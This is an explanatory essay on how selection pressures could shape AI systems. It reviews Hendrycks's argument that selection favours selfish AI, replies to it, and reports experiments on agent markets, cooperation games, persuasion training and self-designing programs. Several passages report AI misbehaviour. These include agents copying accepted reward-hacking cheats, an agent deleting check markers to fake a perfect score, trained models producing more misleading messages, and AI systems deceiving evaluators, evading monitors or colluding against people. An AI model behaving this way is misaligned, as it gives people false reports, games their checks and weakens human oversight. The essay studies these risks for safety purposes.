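### What sustains altruism

Animals often help one another, so selection doesn't always produce selfish individuals. Hendrycks considers four explanations for this helping and asks whether each would extend to people and AI.

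Kinship is the best understood. An animal can spread its genes by helping relatives that carry them, and Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, says when this pays:

r × b > c

Here r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. Selection favours helping a full sibling, with an r of 0.5, if the benefit is more than twice the cost. (Hendrycks states the inequality backwards, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.) People and AI systems have almost no heritable information in common, so r is close to zero and kinship gives an AI no reason to help a person. Two copies of the same model have an r of 1, so selection on the model's design could favour one copy helping another whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Kinship might therefore lead AI systems to favour one another over people.

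Reciprocity, the exchange of favours, also works between strangers. Hendrycks expects it to protect people only while they have something to offer, and points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens. But some of his other examples suggest that cooperation depends on what a partner supplies rather than how intelligent it is. People depend on gut bacteria to digest some of their food, and corals receive up to 90% of the organic material that the algae living inside them produce. A weaker partner is safe as long as it supplies something that the stronger one can't get more easily elsewhere. People currently supply AI systems with electricity, chips, money and permission to operate. How long AI systems will need people for these things depends on how much of the work AI takes over.

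People can also help those with a good reputation and refuse everyone else. As Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, explain, this strategy can resist freeloaders if

q × b > c

where q is the probability of knowing the other party's reputation. If help is worth twice what it costs, people need to know reputations more than half the time. Customers can treat AI systems in the same way, and in at least one formal model selection favours systems that help people. But customers can't punish harm that they never discover, so a system that hides its misbehaviour lowers q.

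Group selection favours cooperation when cooperative groups outcompete others. But Hendrycks argues that AI-only groups would eventually do better than groups that include people, because people would slow a group down. If so, competition between groups would push people out. He also notes that chimpanzees cooperate within their troop and attack other troops, so AI systems could cooperate closely with one another and still be hostile to people. Whether people slow a group down varies with the task and will change as AI improves.

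Finally, highly intelligent systems might work out that harming people is wrong. Hendrycks says this would protect people only if three things were true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AI systems act on them. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all three would be about 51%. He especially doubts the second, because an AI trying to maximise total pleasure might replace people with digital minds that use less space and energy.

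These arguments show that people can't count on any of the four mechanisms, but not that selection will favour AI systems that harm people. An AI with no evolved reason to help someone may also gain nothing by hurting them. Harmful systems can spread only if the harm, or something that comes with it, makes them more successful.

### Hendrycks's countermeasures

Hendrycks places more hope in incentives, something like a conscience, and institutions. He concedes that all of his proposals have flaws:

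| Countermeasure | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Better training objectives | Developers reward the behaviour they want | Systems exploit loopholes or behave well only during tests |
| Moral parliament | An AI simulates delegates for several moral theories, who bargain and vote | It makes extreme choices less likely but guarantees nothing |
| Honesty checks | Inspectors compare an AI's statements with its internal beliefs | An AI may hold false beliefs about its own plans |
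| Artificial conscience | A separate module blocks immoral actions | Selection may favour systems that get around it |
| Inspection | People or other AI systems search a network for signs of deception | Networks may be too complex to understand |
| AI "Leviathan" | Many AI systems band together against any that seeks too much power | One system may be stronger than all the rest, or the group may turn on people |
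| Regulation | Governments check systems before release, as they do with aircraft | Aviation rules often follow accidents, and AI rules would have to come first |

Loopholes in objectives are an old problem. Hendrycks tells of a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for pulling a drowning child out of the Seine. The dog then pushed several other children into the river and rescued them before people realised what it was doing.

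He argues that several imperfect safeguards together are much better than one. If five safeguards each miss one in five dangerous systems and fail independently, only about one dangerous system in 3,000 gets past all five. But if the same kind of deception defeats all of them, one in five still gets through. Selection makes this worse because the systems that stay in use are the ones that pass every check, whether they are safe or good at evading checks.

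The first five countermeasures also apply to one system at a time. If they make a system slower or more expensive, a developer who skips them gains an advantage, which is the problem in the race models. So the other measures depend heavily on regulation and on agreements between rivals. Hendrycks ends by calling for unprecedented cooperation among companies and countries, and for more safety research.

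Hendrycks's third recommendation is to give AI systems no rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's power to decide which systems spread. Withholding rights could be a serious wrong if some AI systems could suffer, so he advises against building any that can.

### Whether buyers would choose docile systems

Boudry and Friederich reply that buyers and developers can select for docility, as dog breeders did. They argue that the selfishness Hendrycks predicts comes from selection without a breeder.

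They also distinguish the biological sense of "selfish" from the ordinary one. Biologists sometimes call genes selfish because they act as if they wanted to be copied. In that sense, the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate people by producing floppy ears, but this doesn't make spaniels dangerous. An AI that spreads because people like it could be just as harmless.

An article on the website Human Progress argues that current pressures mostly favour the opposite of selfishness, since people want friendly AI that doesn't harm them. A company whose chatbot encouraged suicide would rush to fix it. This is good evidence about harm that users notice and object to, but the buyer is not always the person the system affects. A debt collection agency, for example, might choose the AI that frightens debtors most effectively.

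Hendrycks expects competition to limit developers' freedom to choose their systems' traits. They could choose unselfish systems, but if these are less competitive, other developers will build selfish ones and take their customers. He therefore regards most choices by AI companies as natural selection carried out by people. This argument is persuasive only where selfish traits make a product more competitive, and docile products are often more competitive.

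Deception is a harder problem for Boudry and Friederich, because an AI that understood how people were selecting it could pretend to be docile. They answer that an AI would pretend only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. But selfishness could have another source. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that most writers on AI takeover rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to achieve if a system keeps itself running and gains power. The essay calls the assumptions behind this idea contested, but if they are right, an AI could acquire a motive to deceive its developers without any history of natural selection.

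Boudry and Friederich add that deception would count as Darwinian only if it built up over many generations without developers noticing and stopping it. Testing can miss deception, but the deception will keep spreading only if it also makes the AI more successful. Suppose that out of 100 variants of an AI, 89 behave well, ten misbehave openly and one misbehaves only when nobody is watching. If developers delete the ten, the share of the hidden one rises from 1% to just 1.1%. If its hidden misbehaviour also gave it a 10% advantage in each generation, it would outnumber the well-behaved variants after 48 generations.

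### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not erode safety, citing aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and they lose business when they seem careless. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and led to costly settlements, which contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Critics once predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would lower safety standards, yet nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents.

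The aviation and nuclear industries are both heavily regulated, so neither shows what competition alone would have done. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that regulation helped make flying safer, and cite analysts who think nuclear rules have become excessive. Hendrycks argues for regulating AI by pointing to US aviation, where regulators must approve an aircraft's design before it enters service, and where deaths in commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years.

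Two success stories also can't show how often competition makes a technology safer. Airline passengers have a strong reason to care about safety because they are on board when a plane crashes. Leaded petrol worked well for drivers but its fumes harmed everyone nearby, and it stayed on sale for decades. AI could resemble either case, depending on whether its dangers fall mainly on users or on other people.

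Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two ways in which AI differs from aircraft and reactors. First, AI has so many uses that regulators can't list every way it might fail. Boudry and Friederich reply that many uses also mean many kinds of testing, and see no reason why these tests would favour selfishness. Second, engineers don't fully understand how AI models work. The two again cite breeders, who succeeded without understanding genes.

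However, they also mention that breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. Selection made these potatoes harmful without making them selfish, because the breeders selected traits they could see and did not notice a harmful one that came with them.

### Harm without selfishness

If selection can cause harm in this way, looking for selfish AI may miss much of the danger. A 2026 paper by Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao in *Philosophy of Science* is titled *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. Pilgrim and colleagues cite it among several works that warn of AI evolving out of control. Their own experiment with simulated markets shows how harm can arise without a selfish motive.

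Accuracy fell to 10% in the market that charged only for tokens. The agents there received no feedback and never learned how the market paid them, so they could not have planned to give bad answers to save money.

The fall in accuracy is an example of correlated traits, where selection on one trait also changes the other. Across all 1,751 agents, those that wrote more tokens were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82 (the maximum is 1). The link appeared in every version of the experiment, so it came from the underlying model and not from selection. Prompts such as "Silence is mandatory" saved tokens but stopped agents from writing out their reasoning steps.

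A company that knows only that two traits are correlated can't predict how much one will change with the other. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell by about 1.8 percentage points for every ten tokens that agents saved. In the market that fined errors, accuracy rose by about 4.4 points for every ten tokens they added.

Pilgrim and colleagues call their version without selection the neutral condition. Comparing the markets with it separates the effects of selection from those of rewriting the prompts. The average results in the final round were:

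| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Market fines errors | 94% | 443 |
| Neutral, no selection | 67% | 383 |
| Market charges for tokens | 10% | 160 |

Both differences in accuracy from the neutral condition are statistically significant, as is the drop in token use in the market that charged for tokens. The higher token use in the market that fined errors is not significant, so rewriting or chance could explain it.

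Rewriting probably caused less than half of the rise to 94% accuracy in the market that fined errors. A comparison with the neutral condition, where accuracy had started at 38%, gives an estimate of about half. But the neutral condition replaced two agents per round, while the market replaced only 0.74 on average, so rewriting had fewer chances to improve the prompts in the market.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times and treated each run as a single observation, because agents in the same run were often related. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every surviving agent descended from the same founder. Counting 20 such agents from one run as 20 separate observations would overstate the evidence.

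Ten runs are enough to detect a large, consistent effect. Accuracy rose in all ten runs of the market that fined errors, and ten runs would all move in the same direction, up or down, by chance only about once in 500 experiments. The rise in accuracy in the neutral condition is significant on its own (p = 0.039), but not after correction for the study's 12 tests (p = 0.117). More runs could show whether rewriting alone improves accuracy.

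Repeating the experiment could not show that other markets would behave the same way, because every agent used the same model and did the same kind of arithmetic, and no market priced both accuracy and tokens. Most real customers would also stop paying for a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. The result applies better to work that customers can't easily check, such as legal research or medical advice, where a cheaper system could spread before anyone noticed it was worse.

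Hendrycks could still call these agents selfish, because prompts that gave useless answers spread at the customer's expense. Pilgrim and colleagues say the behaviour resembles selfishness in his sense. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what developers should look for. Checking these agents' calculations would have revealed the problem, but checking them for a desire to survive would not.

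### Cooperation across generations

Selection can also favour cooperation. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes had groups of 12 language-model agents play a donor game. Each agent started with ten units. In each round, the agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair decided how much to give the other, which received twice that amount. Everyone could get richer if everyone gave, but each agent did best by keeping its own units. No two agents met twice, so a donor could gain from giving only through its reputation.

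After 12 rounds, the richer half of the group survived and six new agents replaced the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, and the process continued for ten generations. Groups of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, and did even better when they could pay to punish others. OpenAI's GPT-4o agents became less trusting over the generations. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash agents scored between the two but improved little. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

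The experiment included selection, because poor agents disappeared and rich ones passed on their strategies, but it doesn't show how much of the change selection caused. It had no neutral condition, so one model may have written more generous strategies each time it read the previous ones, even without selection. The agents also knew that the best half would survive and could plan accordingly. Pilgrim and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid both problems.

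All the players in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment were AI agents. The agents' cooperation fits Hendrycks's prediction that AI systems could develop reciprocity among themselves and leave people out. Vallinder and Hughes accept that such cooperation isn't always good for people, since the agents could collude against them.

### Training for an audience's approval

Buyers who can select for docility can also select for other traits they like. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A third model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two messages. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both messages.

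The table gives results for the second method. The win rate is how often the trained model beat its untrained version. A separate model, GPT-4o, judged which messages were misleading.

| Task and model | Misleading before training | Misleading after training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.3% | 50.5% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | 2.6% | 55.9% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.2% | 53.0% |
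| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 54.9% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.8% | 57.5% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | 5.5% | 52.4% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to be truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The largest was on social media, where the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation almost tripled.

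The results don't show that success required dishonesty. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. In sales, Qwen made more false claims but gained almost no customers, while Llama gained many more customers with a smaller relative increase in false claims. Misleading the audience may sometimes have been a side effect of learning to write more persuasively, much as wrong answers were a side effect of using fewer tokens.

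This experiment shows the effects of training. El and Zou changed each model's weights directly, and no population of AI systems competed to survive. The selection was among messages, since only the winning ones became training material. A company that trained its assistant this way and then released the version that sold best would add selection between versions.

The experiment still weakens the argument that buyers will keep AI honest. The simulated audience saw only the competing messages, so it could not check them against the facts. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. Buyers who want accurate information may still choose a misleading pitch if they can't tell that it is misleading.

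### Cheating that spreads by imitation

AI agents can also pick up bad habits from one another without any training. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026) reported 17 experiments on reward hacking, the practice of passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws. Agents received programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer. They could honestly fail that test or report it, or they could cheat by deliberately writing code that gave the wrong answer, which their instructions forbade.

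OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read the code their teammates had submitted. When that code included a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it included only honest work.

Agents learned a method from the cheat and seemed to treat the word "accepted" as permission to use it. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when a note added that an audit had reversed the decision. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats from the start, 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record also cheated.

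Vaid's results show imitation. Every agent used a model with fixed weights, and the experiments didn't remove failed agents or copy successful ones. Imitation could still be part of a selection process if the habit of cheating is what competes, as when firms copy a successful rival. But the habit would have to last, and here it often didn't. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, little more than the 32% in a comparison group that had not seen an accepted cheat.

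Networks of 256 agents showed the same pattern. Vaid planted one cheat in each network and let agents see the code of six neighbours. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating might last longer in a system that saved successful code in a permanent library or used it to train the next model, but Vaid didn't test this.

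The model also mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. Vaid warns that the ranking may depend on the task, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Even so, an agent's behaviour clearly depends on its training as well as on the agents around it.

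Vaid's experiments with warnings bear on Hendrycks's hope that well-behaved AI systems could restrain the others. When an honest agent warned the team about a faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated if it was already marked as accepted in the record. In another experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second.

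## Selection among AI systems that design their successors

When agents reproduced in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, only their prompts changed. An AI system that designs its own successor could change far more than the prompt in one step. Harris's model, published in April 2026, describes how selection acts on such systems.

Harris starts from the geneticist Ronald Fisher's 1930 theorem that a population's average fitness never falls if offspring are exact copies of their parents. This is the Price equation with fitness as the trait. Suppose half of a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3, for an average of 2. After one generation, the fitter type makes up three quarters of the population and the average is 2.5.

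Mutation can break this rule, since most mutations lower fitness. One of Harris's formulas covers organisms that vary in two traits. If a type sits on a fitness peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation, so many of its offspring fall off the peak that its population multiplies by only 0.76 per generation. A type on a peak half as high but ten times as wide multiplies by 0.90, so the less fit type wins.

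Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, which lets a population settle into a stable mixture of types. An AI, however, may design a successor that has little in common with it, and Harris assumes that its descendants never return to an earlier design. The model therefore places programs on a tree that branches in one direction.

Each program has a fixed probability of proposing each possible successor. These probabilities depend on the program's code, so people don't control them, but people do control fitness. If they give a program a fitness of 2, its successors get twice the computing power it had.

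Fitness doesn't have to rise in such a tree. In the simplest case, each program proposes only one successor, which is half as fit as its parent. Fitness then falls towards zero, and selection can't prevent this because there are no better programs to select.

### How the fitter program can lose

In the tree below, the number after each program is its fitness. Program A might be excellent at the work customers give it but bad at designing successors, and Program B the reverse.

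```
        ┌── A (4) ── A1 (1) ── A2 (1) ── A3 (1) ── ...
Root ───┤
        └── B (1) ── B1 (2) ── B2 (2) ── B3 (2) ── ...
```

If A and B each start with one unit of computing power, their lines then receive:

| Generations later | A's line | B's line | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 10 | 4 | 512 | 0.8% |

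A is four times as fit as B, but its line has almost disappeared after ten generations. Harris measures this long-run success with the lineage exponent:

lineage exponent = the limit of (size of the line after s generations)^(1/s), as s grows

After ten generations, the formula gives 1.15 for A and 1.87 for B. Over more generations, A's early success counts for less, and the values approach 1 and 2.

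The exponent is also a geometric mean of the line's average fitness in each generation. A line whose average fitness alternates between 1 and 4 grows fourfold every two generations, so its exponent is 2, the same as B's.

A program's exponent can't be higher than its parent's, because the parent's descendants include all of the program's descendants. It can be lower, and a branch whose exponent drops below the root's eventually shrinks to a negligible share. In one of Harris's examples, every program has one slightly fitter successor and one slightly less fit, and these differences shrink each generation. Any branch that begins with a less fit successor eventually becomes negligible, although some of its members may be fitter than the original program.

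*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that favoured coding agents with high test scores as parents of new versions, on the assumption that an agent that programs well will also be good at improving itself. Over 80 rounds, the best score on one programming test rose from 20% to 50%. The system did better when it could build on any earlier agent than when it always built on the newest, which suggests that the latest design is not always the best parent.

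Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's score was a poor guide to its potential for self-improvement. They instead estimated that potential from the scores of the agent's descendants, much as the lineage exponent does. Their search produced better agents than earlier methods and used less computing time.

In biology, immediate fitness can be a better guide to long-term success. Khristich, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, grew more than 300 yeast strains together for about 700 generations. The survivors always came from the 5% that were fittest at the start, though the winner sometimes varied between repeats. But selection can also favour a capacity to adapt. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment by Barnett and colleagues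 in which bacteria had to keep switching between two states. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated very easily, which let it switch quickly each time. AI systems that design their successors might differ more in their capacity to adapt than yeast strains do, but no experiment has compared the two.

### Locked copies and the highest reachable fitness

Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies. A developer could come close to meeting the second condition by reserving a tenth of every program's allotment for unchanged copies.

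Suppose η is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 2. Once a program with fitness 1.95 appears, its locked copies multiply by 1.95 per generation. Programs still redesigning themselves pass at least a tenth of their computing power to locked copies, so the self-redesigning group can multiply by at most 1.8, even with a fitness of 2. Locked copies with a fitness below 1.9 also grow too slowly to keep up. The population therefore ends up with locked programs whose fitness is above 1.9, and the same argument works for any threshold closer to 2.

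So almost all the computing power goes to designs that have stopped changing. New designs still matter because a better one can start a new line that also stops changing, but they make up a vanishing share of the population.

A weaker condition would give each program at least a 10% chance of a successor that is as fit as it is. Such a successor may have mostly poor descendants, so good designs can keep getting lost. Harris shows that average fitness might then fluctuate forever. Its long-run geometric mean is only guaranteed not to fall below η times the highest reachable value, which is 0.2 in this example.

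Locking also fails to remove unfit programs if fitness has no upper limit. A new program may be so successful that its descendants outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even if most of those descendants are useless. This can happen repeatedly, so at times most programs have a fitness of zero even though the average fitness is enormous.

### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed speeds

Harris's theorem doesn't give a timescale for any of this. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how fast three kinds of evolution proceed after the environment changes. In the model, each individual chooses one of two actions. Which action succeeds is random, but it is the same for everyone in a generation. A line that always chooses the same action dies out the first time that action fails. A line does best by dividing its members between the actions in proportion to each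 action's chance of success.

In their main example, one action's chance of success changes from 40% to 60%, and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way. Lo and Zhao count the generations until the population has made up 99% of the growth it was losing through outdated behaviour:

| Kind of evolution | How behaviour changes | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Selection alone | 145 |
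| Lamarckian | Individuals also learn, closing 10% of the gap to the best behaviour each generation, and their descendants inherit what they learned | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Individuals also try a new variant of themselves each generation before learning | 6.2 |

Agent-directed evolution takes 3.9 generations when each generation has ten variants instead of one. Darwinian evolution is slow here because a rare type has to spread. Making that type ten times rarer adds about 28 generations, according to Lo and Zhao's formula.

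The ranking holds in the long run only if individuals learn fast enough, which in this example means closing more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. If they close only 1%, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations and is slower than Darwinian evolution.

Agent-directed evolution is faster than Lamarckian evolution partly because Lo and Zhao define it so that every variant moves towards the best behaviour and an outside evaluator always identifies the best variant. Harris's model allows successors to be worse than their parents, so the same speeds may not apply to it. Lo and Zhao also measure speed in generations rather than time, and a generation of AI models can take months.

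### Deception as part of fitness

High fitness benefits people only if it correlates with what they value. Harris shows that if the average usefulness of programs varies smoothly with their fitness and is bounded, the population's expected usefulness approaches the average usefulness of programs with the highest fitness. This does not rule out a catastrophe if a single bad program can cause one, because a few programs may remain far below the highest fitness.

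Fitness may also reward the wrong thing. Harris considers evaluators who give more computing power to programs that seem useful, so that a program gains from real ability and from deceiving them:

fitness = contribution of ability + contribution of deception

Suppose ability can contribute at most 10 points to a program's fitness and deception at most 2. The highest reachable fitness is then 12, which a program reaches only if it is as able and as deceptive as possible. If the conditions for convergence hold and the two traits evolve independently, selection pushes both to their maximum.

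A smaller reward for deception only delays this. If deception adds 0.1 to fitness instead of 2, and one program in 1,000 is fully deceptive while the rest are honest but equally able, the deceptive programs still outnumber the honest ones after 695 generations.

Boudry and Friederich argued that an AI would pretend to be docile only if it were already selfish. Among Harris's programs, deception spreads even without a selfish motive, because evaluators reward it regardless of what first produced it.

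The result depends on the assumption that deception never reduces a program's other sources of success. Harris leaves out the chance that people will catch a deceptive program and stop running it. If a caught program gets nothing, deception in this example gives an advantage only when people catch fewer than one in six deceptive programs per generation. Inspectors would have to keep improving to maintain a one-in-six detection rate, since selection also favours systems that evade checks.

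### Whether a measurable task can stand in for what people want

Harris suggests basing fitness on performance at a well-defined computational task, with no human judgement of the results. Deceiving people would then neither raise nor lower a program's fitness, so a deceptive program would do as well as an equally able honest one. Selection would therefore not increase deception, but it wouldn't remove deception that already exists.

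Harris acknowledges that programs can also exploit the task itself. Lo and Zhao cite a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an automated check looked for signs that an agent had only pretended to use its tools. One descendant got a perfect score by deleting the markers the check relied on. No person judged the result, but the score would have misled anyone who trusted it, so an objective test can still reward something very like deception.

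The test may also accurately measure the wrong thing. Pilgrim and colleagues' market charged agents for every token. This criterion was entirely objective, but accuracy fell to 10%.

Lo and Zhao's model shows why faster evolution makes this worse. Suppose the best behaviour in their example is still 60% but the evaluator's target is 50%. Measured against the evaluator's target, the agents' shortfall shrinks by an average of about 56% per generation. Trying more variants speeds this up, but it only brings the agents to the wrong target sooner.

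The population can recover if some individuals already behave in the best way, since they reproduce faster in the real environment. But the true shortfall eventually shrinks by only about 4% per generation. This correction works because reproduction in the model doesn't depend on the evaluator. If people allocate computing power to AI systems using the same faulty test, there will be no independent check.

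Hiding a test from a program makes it harder for the program to tailor its behaviour to the test. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that one self-improving research agent, AIDE², keeps a change to its own code only after a hidden evaluation. This protects against some kinds of cheating but does not make the test measure what people want.

How well Harris's remedy works therefore depends on the job. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof or whether a program has sorted a list correctly. Nobody has a comparable test for whether advice was wise or whether a successor will be safe in situations its designers didn't foresee. Selecting systems for their proofs would produce systems that are good at proofs, but their other traits could drift or change along with that ability.

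### What the model leaves out

Programs in Harris's model can't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what other programs do, but real AI agents already work together in large numbers. Lo and Zhao give the example of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in which about 10,000 agents shared intermediate findings. The model also adds up the value of each program separately, so it can't represent two programs that are harmless alone but dangerous together.

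Programs also can't change how they design successors in response to people's behaviour. A line could work well for 50 generations and then fail, because the tree allows any sequence of programs, but it couldn't change course because inspectors had relaxed. The people in the model don't learn either. A program's fitness is fixed, so they can't tighten their criteria after a scandal.

The tree also gives every program a single parent, which rules out merging two designs or borrowing a useful part from a rival. Some newer systems already combine evidence from different branches, such as the coding agents described in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which compare results across several lineages before changing their own code. If a good idea can move between branches, a line that dies out may still influence the ones that survive, and its lineage exponent will understate its effect.

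Harris's most important assumption for AI safety is that people control fitness. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers fixed the rule for choosing parents, and the agents could not change it. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes a later system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent judges the coding agents' work before the full test. The reviewer evolves together with the coding agents. People still choose the full test, but selection now depends partly on the judgement of an AI that is also changing.

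## When selection favours AI systems that help people

In Harris's model, people hand out computing power by fixed rules, and the programs don't affect the size of the human population. In Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the behaviour of AI systems affects how fast the human population grows, and people decide which systems to rescue after a failure. Lo and Zhao use the model to examine a guess in Butler's 1863 letter that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on them.

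Lo and Zhao find that AI systems' dependence on people isn't enough for selection to favour helpful systems, because a system that does nothing for people may depend on them just as much. Selection can favour helpful systems if people direct their support to those that have helped them, which Lo and Zhao call targeting. This result conflicts with Hendrycks's conclusion that selection favours selfish AI, but it holds only under conditions that selection can undo.

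### Failures that hit every copy at once

The competitors are lineages. A lineage is a group of AI copies, such as a model family, that share an inherited policy. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, a copy either spends all its resources on producing more copies (the self-directed action) or gives up some of those resources to provide a service to people, such as public health work. A lineage's policy is the share of its copies that help people.

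The model assumes that helping people leaves a lineage with fewer copies than it could have had. A service that customers pay for in full would need no special explanation, because it would spread by earning money.

Copies in a lineage share weights, data and hardware, so a single fault, power shortage or coordinated shutdown can stop them all at once. People then restore some copies, and are more likely to restore the helpful ones. A lineage may also be able to repair itself.

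| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of a shared failure in each generation | 0.02 |
| c | Share of its resources that a copy gives up by helping | 0.05 |
| s | Targeting accuracy: the chance that people restore a helpful copy (for a self-directed copy it is 1 − s) | 0.9 |
| r | The difference between those two chances, 2s − 1 | 0.8 |
| hH | Copies that each restored copy contributes to the next generation | 1 |
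| hA | Copies that each copy contributes after a failure through self-repair | 0 |

Suppose that a self-directed copy produces 1.1 copies in a normal generation, so a helpful one produces 5% fewer, or 1.045. The table follows three lineages through 50 generations, one of which brings a failure:

| Policy | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a failure | Average growth | Size after 50 generations (start = 1) |
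|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never help | × 1.100 | × 0.10 | × 1.080 | 10.7 |
| Help 28% of the time | × 1.085 | × 0.32 | × 1.069 | 17.3 |
| Always help | × 1.045 | × 0.90 | × 1.042 | 7.8 |

The lineage that never helps has the highest average growth but finishes well behind the mixed one. After 49 good generations it would be about twice as large as the mixed lineage. The failure then cuts it to a tenth of its size, but cuts the mixed lineage only to about a third. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a single very bad generation can outweigh a small advantage in many good ones.

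To predict the winner, we therefore have to average the logarithm of growth, since logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

average log growth = p × log(growth in a failure) + (1 − p) × log(growth in a normal generation)

Average log growth is 0.047 for the lineage that never helps, 0.057 for the mixed one and 0.041 for the one that always helps. Luck can put any of them ahead for a while, but its effect on the average shrinks towards zero over many generations. The lineage with the highest average, here the mixed one, eventually outnumbers the others by an arbitrarily large factor.

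Biologists call this bet-hedging. *Adaptive noise* defines it as giving up some average reproductive success in exchange for higher growth over many generations. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012), whose model Lo and Zhao extend, gives the example of animals choosing where to nest. A nest in the valley succeeds when it is sunny, which is 75% of the time, and a nest on the plateau succeeds when it rains. In the paper's simulation, animals that always chose the valley numbered 15.9 million after 13 generations, while those that chose it 75% of the time numbered 31,149. When it then rained, the first group disappeared, and by generation 25 the second had grown to 174 million.

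Hedging has no value when each individual faces its own separate risk, because bad luck never strikes everyone at once. Brennan and Lo show that selection then favours whichever action produces the most offspring on average, which in the example above would be never helping. The argument that selection favours helpful AI therefore depends on copies of a model failing together.

### How much help selection favours

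At the winning share of 28%, the benefit and the cost of a little more help cancel out. One more percentage point of help raises growth in a failure by about 2.5% and lowers growth in a normal generation by about 0.05%, but normal generations are 49 times as common. Solving for that balance in general, when people offer only restoration and their targeting is better than chance, gives

selected share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

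with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any result above 1 counted as 1.

The ratio p/c is the value of help as insurance, which is high when failures are common and helping takes few resources. The formula subtracts two terms from this ratio. The first, (1 − p)(1 − s)/r, accounts for rescues that reach self-directed copies by mistake. The second, (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r, accounts for self-repair, which protects a lineage whether or not it helps people.

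In the example, p/c is 40%, mistaken rescues take away about 12 points, and the selected share is 28%. If AI self-repair is a fifth of human capacity, it takes away another 24.5 points and leaves 3%. Above about 23% of human capacity, selection favours no help at all. The result is just as sensitive to how well people judge:

| Targeting accuracy | No self-repair | Self-repair a tenth of human capacity | Self-repair a fifth of human capacity |
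|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 90% | 28% | 16% | 3% |
| 80% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When people restore copies regardless of what the copies did (s = 0.5), the selected share is zero, no matter how much the lineages depend on people. Helpful AI may still make people more numerous or better at maintaining AI systems, but this benefits every lineage, including those that contributed nothing.

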